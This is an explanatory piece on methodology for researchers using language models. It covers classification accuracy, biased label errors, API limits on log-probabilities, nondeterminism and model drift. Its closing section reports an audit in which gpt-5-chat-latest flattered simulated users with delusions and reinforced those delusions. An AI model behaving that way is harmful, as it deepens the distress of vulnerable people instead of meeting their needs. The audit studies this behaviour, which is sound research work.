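| Task | Jev, prompt only | DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| Customer requests (CLINC150) | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Requests to a home assistant (HWU64) | 90.8 | 93.9 |
| Types of question (TREC-6) | 92.2 | 97.1 |
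| Tone of financial news (FPB) | 75.2 | 87.0 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 51.4 | 70.3 |

DeBERTa overtook Jev on hate speech with 100 to 250 labeled examples, but needed 2,500 to 5,000 on the home-assistant requests. This may be partly because the first task has 3 categories and the second has 64, so both ranges come to roughly 30 to 85 examples per category. On the customer requests, DeBERTa never clearly beat Jev. A 4-billion-weight model fine-tuned with LoRA overtook Jev on every task with at most 2,500 examples, though only narrowly on the customer requests.

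Jev does well on customer requests because a label such as "book a flight" needs no explanation, but hate speech annotators follow rules that aren't stated in the label. In one dataset that Šuppa and Kopčan used, the label "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Annotators gave the label to 150 of the test posts, while Jev gave it to 85, based on its literal meaning. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to unstated rules like this. Writing the rules into the prompt helped by only 2.5 points on average, so labelled examples seem to convey a good deal that written rules leave out.

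Results are similar for closed models that write text. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) covers relation extraction, in which a model identifies relationships described in a sentence, such as a person founding a company. A fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion weights averaged 0.82 over seven datasets, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the prompts included examples.

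Scores were closer for detecting anxiety in social media posts. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846, fine-tuned BERT 0.824 and GPT-5.6-luna 0.806. With keywords removed from the posts, BERT fell to 0.694 and GPT-5.6-luna only to 0.720. BERT's lead over GPT-5.6-luna therefore depended on the keywords and might not carry over to posts that describe anxiety without naming it.

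None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which would probably narrow some of the gaps. But even a stronger model can't apply an annotation rule it hasn't been given. It makes sense to label a few hundred texts first, test a prompt on them, and fine-tune only if the prompt doesn't perform well enough.

### How wrong labels change a study's conclusion

Researchers usually want labels to answer a further question, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. An accurate model can still give the wrong answer if it makes more errors on one party's texts than on the other's. Suppose each party's manifestos have 1,000 sentences, of which 400 are right-wing. The model misses 5% of these in the Conservative texts and 25% in the Labour texts, so it counts 380 and 300. It has labelled 94% of all sentences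 correctly, but a standard statistical test would show a clear difference between the parties where none exists.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such mistakes happen. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. "LLM hacking" is their name for a wrong conclusion that comes from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. These are their error rates for four of the models:

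| Model | Finds a difference that isn't there | Misses a real difference | Gets the direction wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three error rates, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. It doesn't estimate how many published findings are wrong, because nobody knows how often researchers test for differences that don't exist. The models are also old by now. But the best downloadable models were as reliable as GPT-4o, so paying for a closed model didn't reduce the risk of these errors.

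On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. Someone who wanted a particular result could also try different combinations until one produced it. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference.

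Yang and Wang (2026) show in *Benchmark Illusion* why accuracy is a poor guide. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.0, labels that were 85% accurate with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two sets of labels that were about 94% accurate but had uneven errors gave 0.37 and 1.43. They also reanalysed two published studies with eight downloaded models. In a trial of a reading programme, the effect on pupils' writing was 0.44 using human graders' scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 using the models' scores. In a study of Russian state television, human labels showed that reports credited officials with good economic news more often than they blamed them for bad news. Two of the eight models gave the opposite result. A researcher who changes models halfway through a project may therefore reverse the finding without noticing, as *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns.

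Baumann and colleagues found that human labels gave the best protection against error. With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% or more with uncorrected model labels. Such a small sample misses many real differences, but with 1,000 human labels the overall risk was about 20%, lower than with any model. Statistical methods that use human labels to correct a model's errors also reduced false positives, but they increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

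Fine-tuned classifiers can make uneven errors too, but a researcher who has trained one already has human labels to check it with. The check has to compare error rates between the groups in the study. In the manifesto example, a sample of 200 hand-labelled sentences from each party would include about 80 right-wing ones, of which the model would miss about 4 for the Conservatives and 20 for Labour.

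## What can be measured through an API, and what stays out of reach?

A researcher using an API can measure what a closed model writes and, with some models, how probable each word of that output was. The researcher can't access the probabilities of text the model didn't write, the activity inside the network or the training data. Michaelov and colleagues call this the information restriction problem. It would remain even if a company never changed its model.

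| Measurement | What a researcher can do with it | Least access that provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Score answers and count how often each one appears | Chat product |
| Log-probabilities of the output | See how strongly the model favoured its own words over a few alternatives | Some APIs |
| Log-probabilities of chosen text | Compare two sentences that the researcher wrote | Open weights (once also GPT-3's API) |
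| Full output distribution | Compare all possible next tokens, however unlikely | Open weights |
| Activations | Look for the place where a network represents, say, singular and plural | Open weights |
| Gradients | Calculate how a small change to a weight or an input would alter the output | Open weights |
| Training data and checkpoints | Find out what the model learned from, and when | Fully open model |

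Generated text is enough to evaluate a model when the answer is a label from a fixed list, because a program can compare it with human labels. Free text is harder to score. A program that accepts only "Paris" will mark "The capital is Paris" as wrong, and a second model that grades the answers also makes mistakes. Michaelov and colleagues describe all the automatic scoring methods in use as brittle and noisy.

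A researcher can also estimate probabilities from text alone by repeating a prompt and counting the answers. This works for common answers but takes many repetitions for rare ones. In the sentence about the sweater, "water" had an invented probability of 0.0001, so 100,000 repetitions would produce it only about ten times.

### A grammar test with log-probabilities

To test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher can use sentence pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", from Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). Linguists call this a minimal pair because the sentences differ only in the feature under test.

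A program runs each sentence through the model and reads out the probability of each token given the tokens before it. These numbers are invented, with log-probabilities in brackets:

| Token | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Every | 0.002 (−6.2) | 0.002 (−6.2) |
| child | 0.05 (−3.0) | 0.05 (−3.0) |
| has / have | 0.04 (−3.2) | 0.001 (−6.9) |
| studied | 0.002 (−6.2) | 0.003 (−5.8) |
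| full stop | 0.1 (−2.3) | 0.1 (−2.3) |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −20.9 | −24.2 |

The difference is 3.3, and e^3.3 is about 27, so the model gives the grammatical sentence about 27 times the probability of the other one and passes on this pair. The researcher repeats the test on hundreds of pairs and reports the share that the model passes, where guessing would give 50%.

Both sentences are very improbable, as nearly all specific sentences are. The grammatical one has a probability of roughly one in a billion, which is too low to measure by generating text and waiting for the sentence to appear. The comparison is still fair because the sentences have the same length and differ by only one word.

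Without log-probabilities, the researcher has to show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is better English. This is a different test, since the model now has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and match the better one to its number. A small model might nearly always write "has" after "Every child" and still get the question wrong. It might also tend to answer "1" whatever the sentences are, which is why Hu and Levy asked each question with the sentences in both orders and averaged the results.

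### What Hu and Levy found

Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with three ways of asking. They used three sizes of Flan-T5, a downloadable Google model with 80 million to 3 billion weights, and three models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. They tested the models on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judging sentences one at a time, and choosing the better of two sentences. The last two tasks used 735 minimal pairs.

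Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best score. The few exceptions included the two GPT-3.5 models, which did relatively well when asked about plausible endings. Every model that scored above chance did better when the question showed both sentences than when it showed only one. The answers matched the measured probabilities less well as the task moved further from predicting the next word.

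A wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the grammar. Hu and Levy cite a 2023 paper by Roni Katzir, who argued that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition after asking ChatGPT to compare two sentences. Katzir's conclusion may be right, but that test can't establish it. Hu and Levy compare the gap between what a model has learned and how it answers to linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion.

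None of the prompts in these experiments contained worked examples, which might have helped, and the models are now several generations old. A leading model of 2026 would probably answer simple questions about verb agreement almost perfectly. But Michaelov and colleagues warn that questions about grammar favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so such questions can make a closed model look further ahead of an open one than it is. Even a high score would still measure how well the model judges sentences, while the researcher wanted to know what it tends to write.

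Hu and Levy recommend prompting the model when the answer is open-ended or the question is hard to turn into probabilities, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less grammatical.

### Confidence and calibration

Anyone who relies on a model's answers wants to know how far to trust each one. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure this, a researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence and computes:

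calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and answers another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The confidence in this formula can be either the probability that the model assigned to its answer or a number that the model wrote when asked how sure it was. Michaelov and colleagues use medical diagnosis to show why the two differ. A doctor could ask for the three most likely diagnoses with a percentage for each, but the model would generate these percentages like any other text. It can't look up its own output distribution to report it. It might give "migraine" a probability of 0.55 and then write "90% certain", perhaps because confident phrases often follow a diagnosis in its training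 text.

A model's stated confidence can still be useful. An API user can ask a few hundred questions with known answers and check how often the answers marked "90% certain" are correct. If 70% are, the user can read "90%" as 70%, at least for that model, prompt and kind of question. The check is necessary because earlier research that Hu and Levy cite found chatbots' expressions of confidence and doubt to be poorly calibrated.

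Output probabilities can mislead because a model can express one answer in several ways. If it assigns 0.50 to "heart attack" and 0.45 to "myocardial infarction", it has put 95% of its probability on a single diagnosis. A researcher who looks only at the top answer would see 50% and conclude that the model was uncertain.

### What providers have exposed

GPT-3's API could return log-probabilities for text supplied by the customer. Hu and Levy used this feature to score whole sentences. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's API returned no token probabilities for chat models at the time. Two days before a conference accepted their paper in 2023, OpenAI removed the feature from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as well. Providers restricted such outputs because researchers had used them to recover proprietary details of closed models. In early 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed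 model since GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1 (2021) that let users look up the probability of a token of their choice.

Researchers can still get a short list of likely tokens. OpenAI's older text-completion interface allowed five per position, according to the documentation quoted in 정람지's blog post *openai api 인자 : logprobs* (2025). The chat interface allows up to 20, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. The API returns these lists only for positions in the model's own output, so researchers can't simply submit the five-token sentence in the table above for scoring.

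Researchers can still make some comparisons from a list of the 20 most likely tokens. Suppose a model has just written "Every child", and the list for the next position gives "has" a probability of 0.04 and ends with a token at 0.005. If "have" isn't on the list, its probability is at most 0.005, so "has" is at least eight times as likely. If neither word is on the list, the researcher can't tell which is more likely. Chat models are also hard to test this way because they treat "Every child" as a message to answer. The researcher has to tell the model to continue the sentence, so the test again depends on an instruction.

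Typed decision models such as Jev return a probability for each option, and researchers can test how well calibrated these probabilities are. But they are probabilities of answers to a question about the options, so giving such a model the two sentences about the child would repeat Hu and Levy's asking condition.

What researchers can measure depends on the provider and on which of its interfaces they use. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin described requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's interface for programs written for OpenAI's API. The request failed, and a reply confirmed that this interface didn't support them. Michaelov and colleagues found that customers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could have some control over how the system picks tokens, but couldn't make the output fully deterministic.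 They add that providers don't explain how they calculate the log-probabilities they return, and other components around the model may also affect the output.

### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models restrict measurement further. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the settings for log-probabilities, temperature and top-p (which limits the choice to the most likely tokens) whenever reasoning is on. Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore return no log-probabilities. A researcher who needs log-probabilities from this family has to do without its strongest model and without the reasoning that makes the others stronger.

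Customers can't read the reasoning either. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that the API for GPT-5.6 returns reasoning as encrypted items, which a program can send back to continue a conversation. The reply also gives the number of reasoning tokens, so a researcher can see that one question took 4,000 and another 200.

For measuring confidence, the missing log-probabilities are a smaller loss than they seem. The probability of an answer depends on all the reasoning texts, r, that the model might have written first:

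P(answer | prompt) = sum over r of P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r)

Suppose half of the possible reasoning texts end by favouring sentence 1 and half by favouring sentence 2, and the model then gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.99. The log-probability from a single run would suggest near certainty, although the model picks each sentence half the time. Running the prompt 50 times and counting the answers would reveal this, and any API allows it. Open-weight reasoning models have the same problem, but researchers can read and edit their reasoning and see how the answer changes.

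For the grammar test, the loss is complete. Counting answers to a question can't replace the probability of a sentence.

### Activations, gradients and training history

Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. In the grammar study, a researcher could record them after the subject in each of several thousand sentences and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations carry that information. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes from "has" to "have". NDIF and eDIF support this experiment on open-weight models.

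Asking a closed model to explain its answer is no substitute for inspecting its internals. La Malfa and colleagues point out that the service handles a request for an explanation like any other prompt. The explanation is also generated text, and research that Hu and Levy cite shows that such explanations can misrepresent the reasons for a model's prediction.

Gradients can show which input words affected an output most. An API user can approximate this by deleting words one at a time and comparing the answers. But if the API returns only text, the user will miss any effect too small to change the answer. A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer computes gradients at every training step but doesn't share them with the customer.

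Training data and checkpoints let researchers study how a model learns. With a fully open model, a researcher could run the 735 minimal pairs on every checkpoint to see when verb agreement appears, then look up the sentences the model had been trained on by that point. Michaelov and colleagues add that several training runs from different random starting points would support stronger conclusions, because the result of a single run may be a fluke.

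Companies could give outside researchers more access than they do. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that give them some access to material such as checkpoints and training data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. Researchers without such an agreement can measure only what the API exposes.

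### An early list of the API's limits

The AI researcher David Krueger made a short list of ways the GPT-3 API limited research. Krueger had spent only a few hours with GPT-3 and warned that some of the notes might be wrong, but the main limits still apply to closed models. It is hard to study how such a model works without its weights, and researchers can't attach extra output layers to it, for example to predict a sentence's grammatical number from the same activations that predict its next word.

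Krueger complained that fine-tuning through the API didn't allow reinforcement learning (training on a score for the model's output) or control over training settings. New research groups are now worse off at OpenAI, which no longer accepts new customers for self-serve fine-tuning. Krueger also complained of limits on speed and on parallel requests. Speed now depends partly on budget, because OpenAI sells faster processing for some models.

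The first item on the list is harder to check. Krueger thought that full access creates a different mindset, in which people play with a model on a whim and discover things they weren't looking for. This is plausible, and people with suitable hardware can now experiment this way with open-weight models far stronger than GPT-3.

The list doesn't mention log-probabilities, probably because GPT-3's API still provided them. Researchers have since lost one of the most useful measurements they had.

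### OpenAI's perplexity data

In November 2026, OpenAI published perplexity figures for its models, which outsiders can't measure themselves. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, released them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a first step, and proposed that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

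The calculation uses the same log-probabilities as the grammar test. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each correct next token and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The log-perplexity of the grammatical sentence above is 20.9 / 5, or about 4.2, where lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These are much lower because they come from computer code, which is more predictable than a sentence without context. They correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token (e to the power of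 minus the log-perplexity).

OpenAI tested 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had held out from training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

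It is hard to say what this means for the models people use, because the figures describe base models, before the later training that turns them into assistants and reasoning models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, and that most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training. The amount of held-out text was also small, so the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

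Log-perplexity is averaged per token, so it also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models give a document the same total log-probability, −900, but one tokenizer cuts it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. The models' log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00, although they predict the document equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but different tokenizers and test texts make two companies' numbers hard to compare.

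Nobody outside OpenAI can settle these doubts, because the test text is private and the API doesn't score text that a customer supplies. With open-weight models, outsiders can do the whole calculation themselves. Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight base models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and compared it with the Epoch AI capability scores of the reasoning models built on them. At a fixed perplexity, the scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%), so a large part of recent progress doesn't show up in perplexity. Ivanov got similar results with code, web text and a mixture of pretraining data, a check that OpenAI's published figures don't allow. Ivanov says it is uncertain whether closed models follow the same pattern.

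## Does the same prompt to the same model name give the same answer?

Often it doesn't, for either of two reasons. A single version of a model can answer the same prompt differently each time because of random sampling and rounding errors. The provider can also replace the version behind a name or change the software around it, which researchers call drift. Someone who measures 80% accuracy in March and 74% in June has to work out which cause is responsible. Repeating the prompts averages out the randomness but can't recover a version the provider has replaced.

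### Sampling and temperature

When a model picks its tokens at random, the temperature setting T changes the odds between any two of them:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

In the sentence about the sweater, "clothes" had an invented probability of 0.30 and "leaves" 0.02, so the odds were 15 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 225 to 1, and at a temperature of 2 only about 4 to 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most probable token approaches 1. Programs therefore treat a temperature of zero as an instruction to always choose that token, which is called greedy decoding.

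Randomness is not a problem when a study measures how often a model gives each answer, as long as the researcher runs the prompt many times. A researcher who wants one fixed label per newspaper article usually sets the temperature to zero. In theory, this makes the same prompt produce the same text every time, but the text often still varies, both through an API and on a researcher's own hardware.

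### Rounding errors at temperature zero

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every step, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4: the first step gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.

1,000 + (4 + 4): the first step gives 8. Adding it to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

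The exact answer is 1,008. Language models often run in a format called bfloat16, which is less precise than the three digits in this example. More digits reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He added eight high-precision numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

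This explains why the order matters, but not why it would change between two identical requests. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics chip work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for the step that matters here, running a text through a model. When the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the result was identical every time, although the cores were working in parallel.

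The lab attributes the variation to requests from other customers. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up all the numbers for its own part of the output. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the program splits one long sum among several cores and then adds up their partial sums. The order of addition therefore depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The server would give the same results if exactly the same set of requests arrived again, but each customer sees only their own request.

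The differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the two runs have picked different words, each continues from its own text, so they can end up with different answers.

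Horace He gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so this first difference would not matter to a researcher checking facts.

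Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers so that they add in the same order for any batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time needed to generate 1,000 short texts from 26 seconds to 42. The developers of SGLang, a free program for running language models, adopted the fix within two weeks (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Anyone who holds a model's weights can now switch the fix on, while customers of a closed model depend on the provider to do so.

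The fix makes repeated runs agree on one machine. A second team with a different type of chip or different software may still get another answer, though it will get that answer every time. Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect test scores. They ran four open-weight models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points:

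| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9-point figure is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by about one point. Reasoning models generally varied more because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a near-tie between possible next tokens at any point can change the text that follows. A model that only has to write "positive" or "negative" has far fewer chances to diverge.

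Calculating in 32-bit precision removed nearly all of the variation. Yuan and colleagues recommend it to anyone who reports a single greedy run. They also wrote a program that saves memory by storing the weights at two bytes each and converting them only for the calculation. For groups with enough computing power, they prefer several runs with random sampling, reported as an average with error bars. API customers can't choose the precision, so only the advice about repeated runs applies to them.

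### What a seed setting promises

Some APIs let the customer set a seed, the starting number for the program that makes the random draws. The same seed produces the same draws, which removes one source of variation at temperatures above zero but doesn't prevent variation from rounding errors.

OpenAI introduced the seed setting in November 2023 and promised outputs that would "mostly be identical". Each reply also included a system fingerprint, a code for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced it. Customers could tell from a new fingerprint that OpenAI had changed something, which the company expected to happen a few times a year, but not whether the change was a new chip or a new model.

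OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) shows that answers can still differ slightly when the seed is fixed. The company asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, using the same seed and a temperature of zero. All five replies had the same fingerprint, but only two of the texts were identical. The others told much the same story about NASA's Perseverance rover in slightly different words. In an earlier set, without the seed and at a higher temperature, one text reported the launch of a crewed mission instead.

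Other companies make no stronger promises. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer outputs generally vary more. The software library LangChain describes the seed for Google's models as a best effort without a guarantee.

OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide still explains how to use a seed to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, but the current reference for the chat interface marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning that OpenAI advises against relying on them. Users of its strongest models can't request greedy decoding because they have to leave out the temperature setting. Losing the fingerprint is probably more serious than losing the seed, since repeated runs can average out randomness but don't reveal when the provider has changed something.

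### Snapshots, aliases and ChatGPT in 2023

A study can call a closed model by two kinds of name. A snapshot has a date in its name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, and the provider says it keeps that version fixed. An alias, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, refers to whichever version the provider has currently assigned to it. A program that calls an alias may therefore use different models on different days without any change to its code. If a paper reports only the alias, readers cannot tell which model produced the results. Snapshots reduce this versioning problem, but customers have to trust the provider that nothing has changed, unless they test the model's identity from outside.

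In the best-known measurement of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because they used dated snapshots, they knew that the versions differed. They wanted to find out how much this would matter to someone whose alias had moved from one to the other.

One task was to decide whether a number such as 17,077 is prime, and the prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The paper's first version used 500 numbers. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to 4 because it stopped writing out steps and answered only "No".

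Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Users had suspected for months that OpenAI was cutting the model's quality to save money, which the company denied.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that all 500 numbers were prime. Without testing any of the numbers, a model could have scored 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "composite" (not prime).

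Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that the models couldn't succeed through easy clues, such as a number being even. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of the numbers prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The March version of GPT-4 often listed the possible divisors correctly, then answered that none of them worked without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and differed only in which answer they tended to guess.

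A model's capabilities, what it can do, are distinct from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Capabilities come mainly from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for an update. Fine-tuning is cheap, so companies do it regularly, and it can bring out or suppress existing capabilities. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) described the result as a change in behaviour with no evidence of lost capability, and said users needed slightly different prompts to get the old performance.

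Chen and colleagues then revised their test. They kept 500 primes and added 500 composites, drawn evenly from all the composites in the range. GPT-4 now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On this balanced set, a model that always says "prime" gets all 500 primes right and all 500 composites wrong:

(500 + 0) / 1,000 = 50%

A model that always answers "composite" also scores 50%. The March version of GPT-4 did much better than either, so it can't have given the same answer every time. If it was right on 97.6% of the primes, as before, it must have been right on about 70% of the composites to average 84.0%. By the same calculation, the June version was right on almost all the composites and hardly any of the primes.

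However, evenly drawn composites are often easy. The numbers in the test ran from 1,000 to 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who looked only at the last digit, and called every other number prime, would score about 84% on the balanced set:

| Rule or model | 500 primes | Composites without small factors | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
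| Always says "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Looks only at the last digit | 100% | 0% | about 84% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | Almost none right | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | Almost all right | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | Mostly right | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | Mostly wrong | 76.2% |

The March version of GPT-4 gave results very similar to those of the last-digit rule on all three tests. Its 84% score therefore isn't evidence that it could test whether numbers are prime, though the similarity doesn't prove that it used the rule.

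Chen, Zaharia and Zou were right that the same prompt gave much worse results in June, and the balanced data show that this wasn't only an effect of testing primes. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, the fall doesn't show that the model lost a mathematical ability. But they went too far in calling all four versions equally bad, because the March version of GPT-4 was more useful than the June version on ordinary numbers.

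The results of another test in the revised paper are harder to explain by guessing. A number is "happy" if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 19 gives 1 + 81 = 82, then 64 + 4 = 68, then 36 + 64 = 100, then 1. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the happy numbers in a range, it was right 83.6% of the time in March and 35.2% in June. In June it usually answered that there was only one. Without the instruction to think step by step, it scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so the instruction raised accuracy by almost 57 percentage points in March but only about 3 in June. The March version could evidently do the task, but the June version seems to have stopped following the instruction that made this possible, a change in behaviour that would ruin a study that relied on the prompt.

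The programming results also support the reply. In March, 52% of GPT-4's answers to 50 programming problems ran as submitted. In June only 10% did, because the new version wrapped its code in formatting marks. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems. A researcher who read a few of the raw answers would have found the problem in minutes, but an automated pipeline would have recorded a sharp drop in performance.

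### A reversal under one API name

With the dated snapshots of 2023, researchers could at least tell when the model had changed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) describe a larger change that happened while the model's name stayed the same. They were auditing how chatbots respond to users who show signs of delusion or believe in conspiracies. In one opening message, the simulated user had slept two hours and thought the lifts in their building were responding to their thoughts.

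An open-weight model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Graders marked each of the chatbot's replies for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing and suggesting professional help. They scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength. Samuel Paech had run the same kind of test for the SpiralBench benchmark in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out. Kirgis and colleagues repeated it in early October with 14 of SpiralBench's 30 opening messages and compared the two sets of results on those 14.

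Tests of the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest, gave opposite results in August and October. In August, the model scored roughly ten times as high on harmful behaviours as on helpful ones. In October, the human graders gave its conversations an average of 5.05 points per turn for helpful behaviours and 1.95 for harmful ones, with standard errors of 0.80 and 0.65.

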